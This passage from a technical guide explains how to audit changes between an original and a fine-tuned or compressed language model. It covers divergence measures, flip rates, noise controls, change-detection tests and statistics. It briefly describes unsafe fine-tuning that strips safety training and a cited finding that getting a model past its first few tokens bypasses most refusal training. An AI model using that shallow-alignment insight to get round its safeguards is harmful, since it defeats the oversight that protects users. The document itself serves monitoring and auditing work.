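Total variation runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is 0.12. As *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) explains, it is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 5 percentage points move to B and 7 to E. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of tokens. Here that set is B and E, which together have a probability of 31% in the original model and 43% in the updated one. Because total variation depends on absolute changes, it can miss a large relative change in a rare token. A token that rises a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, adds only about 0.0005.

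Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proved that a flip, or change in the top token, requires a total variation of at least half the original margin. The old top token's loss and the new one's gain must together close the gap between them, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the example, the margin is 20 points, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.10. The actual total variation of 0.12 was large enough to allow a flip, but most of the probability that moved went to E instead of B.

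Felicio also measured the relation in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore typically corresponded to changes in about 3% of top tokens. Flips were harder to estimate from KL. When a small disturbance doubles in size, the gap between the top two tokens changes by about twice as much, but KL grows about fourfold. The flip rate therefore increases roughly with the square root of KL, and halving KL removes only about 30% of flips. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL also varied fourfold between models and texts.

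KL divergence ranks copies less reliably across different models and texts, which matters for anyone comparing figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. With KL, this happened in 0.2% of pairs when the model and text were the same. Across different models and texts, it happened in 10.8% of pairs with KL and 1.3% with total variation.

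Felicio did not test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the ratio holds for it. The explanation for a ratio near 1 relies on compression disturbing logits much as random noise does, but fine-tuning can raise the logits of particular tokens in every context. An auditor who has both models should count the flips directly.

None of these measures shows whether a change is harmful. Felicio pruned the model Gemma-3-4B (deleted some of its weights) in two ways. The two pruned versions had the same divergence on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy on the problems and the other gained 4.8.

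### What a top-k list loses

Suppose an API returns only the three most probable tokens. The auditor can calculate the remaining probability, 5% for the original model and 10% for the updated one, and treat it as one extra token that combines D and E.

| Measure | All five tokens | D and E merged |
|---|---|---|
| KL(original‖updated) | 0.074 | 0.033 |
| KL(updated‖original) | 0.118 | 0.035 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.021 | 0.008 |
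| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.10 |

KL(updated‖original), the measure most sensitive to E, loses 70% of its value. The missing part is the difference in how the two models divide the remainder. If $q_R$ is the updated model's probability for the remainder, then

$$\text{KL}_{\text{full}} = \text{KL}_{\text{merged}} + q_R \times \text{KL}_{\text{within the remainder}}$$

Within the remainder, the original model gives 80% to D and 20% to E, while the updated model gives 20% to D and 80% to E. The KL divergence between these two splits is 0.832. Multiplying it by the updated remainder of 0.10 gives 0.083, and adding the merged value of 0.035 gives the full 0.118. A KL divergence is never negative, so merging tokens cannot raise the total. The total stays the same only if the merged tokens have the same proportions in both models.

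The merged KL is therefore a lower bound on the true KL. The lists give no upper bound, because the original model could have assigned a token outside its list a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The auditor can calculate both bounds for total variation. In the example, A, B and C contribute 0.075. The remainder contributes at least 0.025 (half the difference between 10% and 5%) and at most 0.075 (half their sum), so total variation is between 0.10 and 0.15.

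The remainder also helps to limit the probability of a missing token, which cannot exceed the remainder or the lowest probability on the list. Suppose the API returns four tokens instead of three. The updated model's list now includes E at 8%. The original model's list contains A to D and leaves 1%, so E had at most a 1% probability and has become at least eight times as likely. If we instead used the lowest listed value, as Chauvin and colleagues did, E would start at 4% and appear only to have doubled. In a real vocabulary, many thousands of tokens share the remainder, so the true increase may be much larger than eightfold.

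If a token is missing from both lists, as E is when each list has three tokens, the auditor cannot tell whether it became more likely. But the remainder doubled, so something outside the list gained probability. Auditors should therefore save the remainder and not rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 100%, because rescaling would hide the increase.

Longer lists can be enough for measuring the average size of a change. Felicio used the original model's 64 most probable tokens plus a remainder, and the full-vocabulary values were typically only 0.3% higher for KL and 0.1% higher for total variation. But this is little evidence that such a list would work in an audit for rare behaviour, because a token that fine-tuning lifts from far down the ranking would be in the remainder. Kocher and colleagues by default take the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, regardless of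 their rank.

Truncation is a more serious problem when the serving software generates only from the top k tokens. The excluded tokens then have zero probability, and if one model can generate a token that the other cannot, KL is infinite in one direction. Price and colleagues ran into this problem when they ran identical weights on two serving programs, each restricted to the top 20 tokens. They estimated a total variation of 0.586 between the two distributions over whole 500-token answers, with about half coming from answers that contained a token one of the programs had excluded. An auditor should turn off such cut-offs before collecting probabilities.

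### Answers can change while accuracy stays level

Flips are also useful for checking benchmark results, because gains and losses can cancel out in an accuracy score. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If an update turns $L$ correct answers wrong and $G$ wrong answers correct, out of $N$, accuracy changes by

$$100 \times \frac{G - L}{N} \text{ percentage points}$$

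Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning. If it then gets 80 of those 600 wrong and 80 others right, its accuracy is still 60%, although 16% of the results have changed and it now misses 13% of the questions it used to get right.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. They compared models quantized with six schemes to their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but with all but one scheme, a substantial share of answers, up to 13.6%, flipped between correct and incorrect. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

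Random damage created about as many correct answers as it destroyed, although one would expect it to destroy more. Dutta and colleagues found that the margin between the two most probable options explains this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the correct ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes also has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming correct, so the gains roughly matched the losses.

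Perplexity can similarly stay level because higher probabilities for some tokens offset lower ones for others. These changes don't cancel out in KL, whose rank correlation with flips on MMLU was 0.981. Flips were less common on easy benchmarks, where margins are large, so an auditor looking for small changes should include difficult questions.

Later work found the same cancellation in fine-tuned models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after further training, counting gained and lost answers separately, since a single average would have hidden both. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, caused substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate losses overall, the largest on questions about culture and general knowledge.

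Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later turn out unlucky, or the reverse. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many to expect. On a test with $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the share of questions that go from correct to wrong by chance is

$$\frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

For the invented model above, with four options and 60% accuracy both before and after training, the formula gives 5.3%. Subtracting this from the actual loss of 8% of all questions leaves about 2.7%. The formula assumes that when a model can't determine the answer, it picks each option with equal probability, and that its guess after training is independent of its guess before. A lightly fine-tuned model that always gives its most probable answer will often repeat its old guess, and the correction then removes too much.

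Flips on a benchmark may also come from a change in answer format. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code gave a number when the test required an option's letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options directly would show whether the model's preference among them had also changed.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a Qwen model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 training steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) evaluated eight checkpoints of each model and found that models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. Eight attempts give a model more chances to be right by luck, so that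 figure overstates how much knowledge the models lost.

### A ready-made report: llama.cpp

An auditor with both sets of weights doesn't have to program all these measures. The open-source software llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, includes a comparison tool that its developers use mainly to check quantized models. According to the tool's documentation, *Perplexity*, the user first runs it on the original model with the option `--kl-divergence-base` to save the model's logits for a text to a file, then runs it on the second model with the same option and file, adding `--kl-divergence`. The same procedure works for a fine-tuned model that shares the original's tokenizer.

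The report contains the mean KL divergence, the share of positions with the same top token, and the change in the probability of the "correct" token, meaning the one that actually comes next in the text. These are some of the documented results for three quantized versions of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 16-bit model:

| Statistic | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence (nats) | 0.0014 | 0.031 | 0.445 |
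| Same top token | 97.7% | 91.9% | 71.1% |
| Mean change in the correct token's probability (points) | −0.02 | −0.60 | −9.12 |
| 1st percentile of that change | −3.7 | −19.6 | −87.2 |
| 99th percentile | +3.5 | +12.1 | +25.9 |
| Largest rise | +28.7 | +95.1 | +94.3 |

The percentiles are often more informative than the means. In the 4-bit version, the correct token's probability fell by 0.6 points on average but rose by 95 points at one position. The documentation recommends comparing the high and low percentiles. If the rises and falls are about equally large, quantization has mostly added noise. If the falls are clearly larger, the model has become worse at predicting the text. These results should be interpreted more cautiously for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning usually raises perplexity on general text even when people prefer the new model's answers. In Tjuatja and Neubig's tests,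 for instance, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.9 per word, and its chat version had 13.9.

The tool has some limits for an audit. The saved file is 37 GiB for Llama 3 on the standard test text, even though the tool rounds the logits to 16-bit integers to save space. Because of this rounding, comparing the 16-bit model with its own saved logits gives a mean KL of 0.00055 instead of zero. That is about 40% of the value for the 8-bit version, so differences of that size mean little. The tool also doesn't list which other tokens became more likely. In the five-token example, if the next word in the text were A, the tool would record a fall of 5 points for A, but the change in E would affect only the KL figure. To find E, the auditor needs the log-probability differences for the whole vocabulary.

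### Choosing a measure

An auditor who has the weights can calculate every measure in the table. The access column gives the least that will do.

| Audit question | Measure | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would greedy generation produce a different next token? | Flip rate | Text, one greedy token per prefix | Any change that leaves the top token in place |
| Was a flip a near-tie or a large displacement? | New rank of the old top token | Top-k list | The exact rank, if it is greater than k |
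| Are the likely continuations still the same? | Jaccard index, or rank-biased overlap if order matters | Top-k lists | The size of changes in probability |
| Which tokens became more or less likely? | Log-probability differences | Full logits; top-k lists give limits for some missing tokens | How often the token will appear in practice |
| Is there new behaviour? | KL(updated‖original) | Full logits; top-k lists give a lower limit | Behaviour that has become less likely |
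| Has old behaviour disappeared? | KL(original‖updated) | Full logits; top-k lists give a lower limit | Newly likely tokens |
| How far apart are the distributions, on a symmetric scale with a maximum? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Full logits; top-k lists give a lower limit | Large relative changes in rare tokens |
| How much probability has moved? | Total variation | Full logits; top-k lists give both limits | Large relative changes in rare tokens |
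| Has the model lost correct answers at the same accuracy? | Lost and gained answers, counted separately | Text | Behaviour outside the benchmark |

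## Separating real change from noise

Running the same model twice on the same text often gives slightly different log-probabilities. Some of the difference between an original and an updated model is therefore noise, and an auditor needs to know how much before attributing the rest to fine-tuning.

### Why one model gives different numbers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model computes a vast number of sums for every token. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that small discrepancies pass from one layer to the next and can eventually change which token the model outputs.

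Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the order varies mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can return different log-probabilities at busy and quiet times. The paper found that another common explanation, that the parallel parts of a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

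Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy generation and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, such software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

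*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers, even with greedy generation. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, have another source of noise. Experts have limited capacity, so other people's requests can affect which expert processes a token (*DiFR*, 2025). A different expert has different weights, so this noise is not only rounding error.

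An auditor with both sets of weights can remove most of this noise by running both models on the same hardware with identical batches, while API customers can only measure it.

### Null comparisons

A null comparison measures the noise by comparing a model with itself. The auditor runs each of the two models twice on the test text and computes the same measures between its two runs as in the real comparison. The results show how large a difference can be when the weights haven't changed.

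The two runs have to differ in every condition that may differ in the real comparison. If the auditor repeats the same batches on the same GPU, the null comparison may show no noise, even though running the two models on different servers would introduce some. Chauvin and colleagues imitated traffic on a public server by mixing 16 test prompts with 48 random ones from real conversations and shuffling them for each run.

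In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran the same test of self-interested behaviour twice on each of 40 model set-ups. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. However, results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so comparing a model with itself on one server can miss some of the noise.

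Outside auditors face a wider range of legitimate variation because honest providers serve the same model in many ways. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an API provider has substituted a different model, so its null hypothesis has to cover all of these set-ups, not just one reference server. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

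KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation can't be negative, so noise always pushes their averages above zero. A mean KL whose confidence interval excludes zero is therefore no evidence of change. The auditor has to show that the mean exceeds the value from the null comparison.

### A test for any change

Log-probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, treats each log-probability from an API as a random draw. The auditor sends the same prompt $N$ times before a suspected change and $N$ times after it, and asks for one token of output each time. For every token $i$ that appears in any of the top-k lists, the auditor calculates its average log-probability before, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and after, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all $n$ such tokens:

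$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If one token's average goes from −0.51 to −0.49 and another's from −2.30 to −2.36, $S$ is 0.04. A permutation test checks whether that is more than noise. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the auditor pools the $2N$ responses, splits them at random into two equal groups many times and recalculates $S$ for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits in which $S$ is at least as large as it was for the original groups.

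The prompt is the single letter "x". It can reveal changes unrelated to the prompt because fine-tuning usually alters weights that the model uses for every input. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest (33 tokens) was only about one percentage point better than "x" at separating altered models from unaltered ones.

TinyChange, the benchmark behind the 290 altered models described earlier, measures how small a change the method can detect. It includes 58 versions of each model, with each kind of alteration made in a range of sizes, each twice the last. Fine-tuning, for example, ranges from one training step on one conversation to 512 steps. Log-probability tracking detected a single step of full fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and the comparison of sampled answers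 only when one in two was.

LoRA updates may be easier to detect in practice than they were in TinyChange, where the updates were very small. Kaplan also used LoRA, but with 6,000 examples, two passes through the data and a learning rate (the size of each training step) 40 times higher.

Chauvin and colleagues describe their method as 1,000 times cheaper than existing ones, based on a year of monitoring costing $0.14 instead of $146. Both figures assume one sample an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting the ten new responses used in their tests would take ten hours. Running a complete test with 20 new responses every hour would cost about $2.84 a year, and the other methods would also cost 20 times as much. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring an output limit of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which could make each request about 12 times as expensive.

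Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. Because they ran so many tests and had no record of the true changes, they used a much stricter threshold than the usual 5%, flagging a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not share details, so it is uncertain how many were real.

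Numerical noise can help detect model changes when an API returns no log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* sends each of many random prompts three times at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts whose first output token varies. The top tokens on these prompts are nearly tied, so even a small change in the weights can change which one is most likely.

### A test for change in one behaviour

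An auditor who knows that a developer has fine-tuned a model already knows that the model has changed, so it is more useful to test whether a particular behaviour has changed by more than an acceptable amount. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, called Behavioral Shift Auditing, in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*.

Both models answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. The test compares the two score distributions, so it can detect a change in how often extreme answers occur even if the average stays the same.

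The test works like a series of bets that the two distributions differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, $\phi$, learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to the original model's scores than to the updated model's. If the scores for a new prompt are $b$ (original) and $b'$ (updated), the test multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

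Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the largest acceptable distance between the distributions. The distance is the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. If the true distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never above 1, so the wealth does not grow on average.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%. The auditor declares a change if it does. This limit holds however often the auditor checks, so they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It also holds if the neural network performs poorly, although the test will then need more prompts.

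Suppose the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.03 per prompt with no tolerance. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 100 prompts, because ln 20 is about 3. A tolerance of 0.02 reduces the average rise to 0.01, so the wealth takes about 300 prompts to reach 20.

Ordinary statistical tests are no longer guaranteed to keep false alarms to their stated rate when an auditor keeps checking and stops at the first positive result. Richter and colleagues compared models with themselves, so any difference detected was a false alarm. Repeating the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the rate for their own test never exceeded 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, these rates mean two false alarms versus at most one, so the experiment illustrates the problem but is too small to measure it precisely.

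In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change even in the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more.

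They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging and rewriting questions, and the resulting models were more toxic. One became more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 at its usual sampling settings and Llama 3 at different settings. At tolerances this low, the test detected all five models in every run of 4,000 prompts.

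The translation experiments show how much the results depend on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set it to the distance between Llama 3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt, then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model. Aya 23 is not a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, so the comparison tested the method but did not audit fine-tuning. The BLEU figures in the table measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

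| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, simple prompt (mean BLEU) | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3, with worked examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya 23 | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | Detected in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts | Not detected in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

With the larger models, Aya 23's average score was 55% higher than Llama 3's, but the test did not flag the difference. Its tolerance was based on the effect of giving Llama 3 worked examples, which alone had improved its score almost as much. Whether the test failed depends on whether the auditor had a good reason for choosing that tolerance. The tolerance is also hard to reuse in other audits, because the estimated distances in one toxicity experiment kept rising as the network estimating them trained on more data.

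The two methods suit different audits:

| | Log-probability tracking | Behavioral Shift Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has anything changed? | Has this behaviour changed by more than the tolerance? |
| Access | Top-k log-probabilities | Text, and a program to score it |
| Data | 20 one-token responses | About 100 to several thousand prompts, answered by both models |
| Can raise an alarm over | New weights, software or hardware | Anything that changes the chosen score |
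| Can miss | Changes that don't affect the first token | Other behaviours, and rare ones such as backdoors |

A customer can run log-probability tracking every hour and use Behavioral Shift Auditing after an alarm. An auditor comparing token probabilities can also use a tolerance, as Behavioral Shift Auditing does, without its betting procedure. For instance, they could fine-tune two control models on the same harmless data with different random seeds and use the divergence between them as the tolerance.

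### Positions within a prompt are not independent

Comparing two models at 100 positions in each of 200 prompts gives 20,000 measurements, but they contain much less information than 20,000 independent ones because positions in the same prompt share a subject and a style, and each position's context includes all the earlier text. If fine-tuning has changed how a model writes about medicine, the token probabilities at many positions in a medical prompt will shift together.

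Suppose that each prompt has $m$ positions and that the measurements at any two positions in a prompt have a correlation of $\rho$. The effective number of independent measurements is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{20{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 1{,}835$$

Even this modest correlation makes the true standard error 3.3 times as large as the one an auditor would get by treating the positions as independent. Lengthening the prompts to 200 positions each raises the effective number of independent positions only to 1,914, and it can never exceed 2,000 however long the prompts are. Doubling the number of prompts instead doubles it to 3,670.

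In practice, the correlation varies between prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that uses the data directly:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2P}{n^2}}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error and $n$ is the number of measurements. To get $P$, the auditor takes every pair of positions within the same prompt, multiplies their deviations from the overall mean, and adds up the products. The added term is large when measurements from the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the mean, and close to zero when they are unrelated.

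Resampling by prompt achieves the same thing and also works for medians and percentiles:

1. For each prompt, keep the measurements from the real comparison and from the null comparison together.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Take all the positions of each prompt drawn.
3. Calculate the statistic for both comparisons and subtract the null value from the real one.
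4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

If several prompts come from one document or paraphrase one question, the auditor should resample them as a group. Kaplan, for example, used six paraphrases of each question and resampled whole questions.

The standard error also shows what an audit could have missed. At a 5% significance level, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors, and halving the smallest change it can detect this reliably takes four times as many prompts. In Kaplan's tests, a Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. The test had only 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 points, so the 8-point drop could be either noise or a real change. To claim that there was no important change, an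 auditor needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within the tolerance.

### Correcting for many tests

Audits usually involve many tests, such as one for each subject, measure or token. If nothing has changed and the auditor runs 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 will be positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, counting each change as real until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, instead of the chance of any false alarm. With $M$ tests, it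 finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/M$, and counts the changes with the $k$ smallest p-values as real.

Suppose an auditor tests ten subjects and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.0053, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, with the other five above 0.2. Without correction, five subjects appear to have changed. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Benjamini–Hochberg, the most lenient of the three, suits an early search because the auditor will check the findings again. Holm is safer for a final claim.

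The correction for multiple tests has to include every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies it to all pairwise comparisons, not only those the user wants to report. Permutation tests need enough random splits, because with 1,000 splits the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. At a significance level of 0.05, a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests requires a p-value of 0.00005 or lower, which takes at least 20,000 splits to measure.

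### Significant changes and important ones

A statistically significant change may be unimportant, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored hosted models by comparing the first tokens of their answers. When their system reported a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, which had nothing to do with fine-tuning. In one of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, the tokens had new names but the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

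The opposite mistake is to dismiss a change because its average is small. Suppose the KL divergence in one audit is 0.011 nats at each of 20,000 positions. In another, it is 0.001 at 19,600 positions and 0.5 at the other 400. The mean is 0.011 in both, but the 99th percentile is 0.011 in the first audit and 0.5 in the second.

An auditor should report the median and the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles beside the mean. Noise also produces a few large values, so each percentile should appear with the same percentile from the null comparison. If only 10 of 20,000 positions had changed, even the 99.9th percentile would miss them, so the auditor should also save the largest shifts and the text around them. Resampling by prompt shows whether a high percentile depends on two or three unusual prompts. It doesn't give a reliable interval for the maximum, because no resample can contain a value larger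 than the largest observed.

Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can hide a change. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan measured seven aspects of alignment in a model trained on harmful medical advice. The overall score did not change, although the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points.

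## Finding which positions and tokens moved

Once a comparison shows more change than noise can explain, the auditor has to find where the change occurred. They can start with individual positions, where the surrounding text helps to explain a change, or count how often each token's probability rises across the whole test set.

### Reading single positions

The simplest method is to sort the positions by KL divergence and read the text around the largest values. For each position, the auditor prints the preceding text, each model's most probable token, and the tokens that rose and fell most. One unusual answer can fill the top of the list, so it helps to take only the top two or three positions from each prompt.

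Tokens can be ranked by their contribution to KL divergence or by their change in log-probability. Jacob and Santiago used KL divergence to compare the base and chat versions of the small model Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the tokens that rose by their contributions to KL(updated‖original) and those that fell by their contributions to KL(original‖updated). These scores pick out changes that users will notice, whereas log-probability differences are better for finding early traces of rare behaviour.

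The token whose probability rose most isn't always the most probable one. In one context, "!" rose most, but the chat model's most probable token was "me". Tokens that fell can also point to side effects. In three of a group of related contexts, "concerns" fell most, which led Jacob and Santiago to suspect that fine-tuning had pushed the model towards more positive language.

Jacob and Santiago also examined a refusal of an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. At one position the chat model wrote "you", while the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99%. When the base model continued from the quotation mark, 92% of its continuations translated the phrase, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". The choice of token at this high-divergence position therefore contributed to the refusal but was far from sufficient to cause it. They describe the findings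 of their two-week project as preliminary.

### Sorting positions by the token's old rank

Reading by hand covers a few dozen positions. To classify all of them, the auditor can look up the original model's rank for the updated model's top token at each position. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this for Llama 2 and its chat version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The chat model answered 1,000 requests with greedy generation, and the base model scored the same answers.

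| Class | Rank of the chat model's token in the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

The share of shifted positions was similarly low for two other pairs of models, both trained with only supervised fine-tuning. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried factual content mostly did not shift. For example, when a user asked about a dog breed, the base model was given the start of the chat model's answer and also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

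Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that such training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant and adds little knowledge. However, the context at each position contains everything the chat model has written so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue an answer that the chat model has started well. An unshifted position shows that the two models agree there, but the base model might never have reached that point by itself.

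The same effect helps explain why the differences shrank as the answers went on. The KL divergence fell with position, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose, approaching 100% near the end. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers and found a similar concentration in the effects of safety training. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They argued that this makes refusals fragile, because an attacker who gets a model past its first few words avoids most of what the safety training changed.

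An auditor should therefore report the openings of answers separately, because an average over a long answer can hide them.

Looking where the original model was unsure can also help. *Nudging* (2024) applied the same rank test to base and aligned models such as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The base model's top token had a probability below 50% at 11% of positions, but those positions included more than 80% of the shifted ones. An auditor with little time could read the low-probability positions first. This shortcut would miss positions where fine-tuning overrode a confident prediction, and those changes can be more surprising.

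### Reinforcement learning changes few positions

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems whose answers a program can check. They used two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. Each version wrote 32 answers to every problem in a mathematics competition, and the team scored those answers with both the trained model and the base model.

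The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start of answers and rose slightly near the end, where models format the result and stop. Individual answers also had isolated peaks in the middle. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions and raised the divergence throughout the answers, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes.

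This result is compatible with the low share of shifted positions that Lin and colleagues found in models trained with supervised fine-tuning, because the two studies measured different things. If a token's probability rises from 55% to 95%, the divergence is large, but the token keeps its rank and the position counts as unshifted. The studies also used different models and texts.

The Qwen team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They had the base model write answers to the competition problems, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models diverged by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse. The table gives the results for the 2024 competition, counting only swaps that changed the token.

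| Model writing most of the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing about 30 tokens per answer with the base model's choices was enough to erase all of SimpleRL's gains, so a low average divergence is poor evidence that two models behave alike. Reading the swapped tokens would not have revealed their importance either, because most of the replacements looked reasonable and many were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. The effect came from the different reasoning that followed the swaps.

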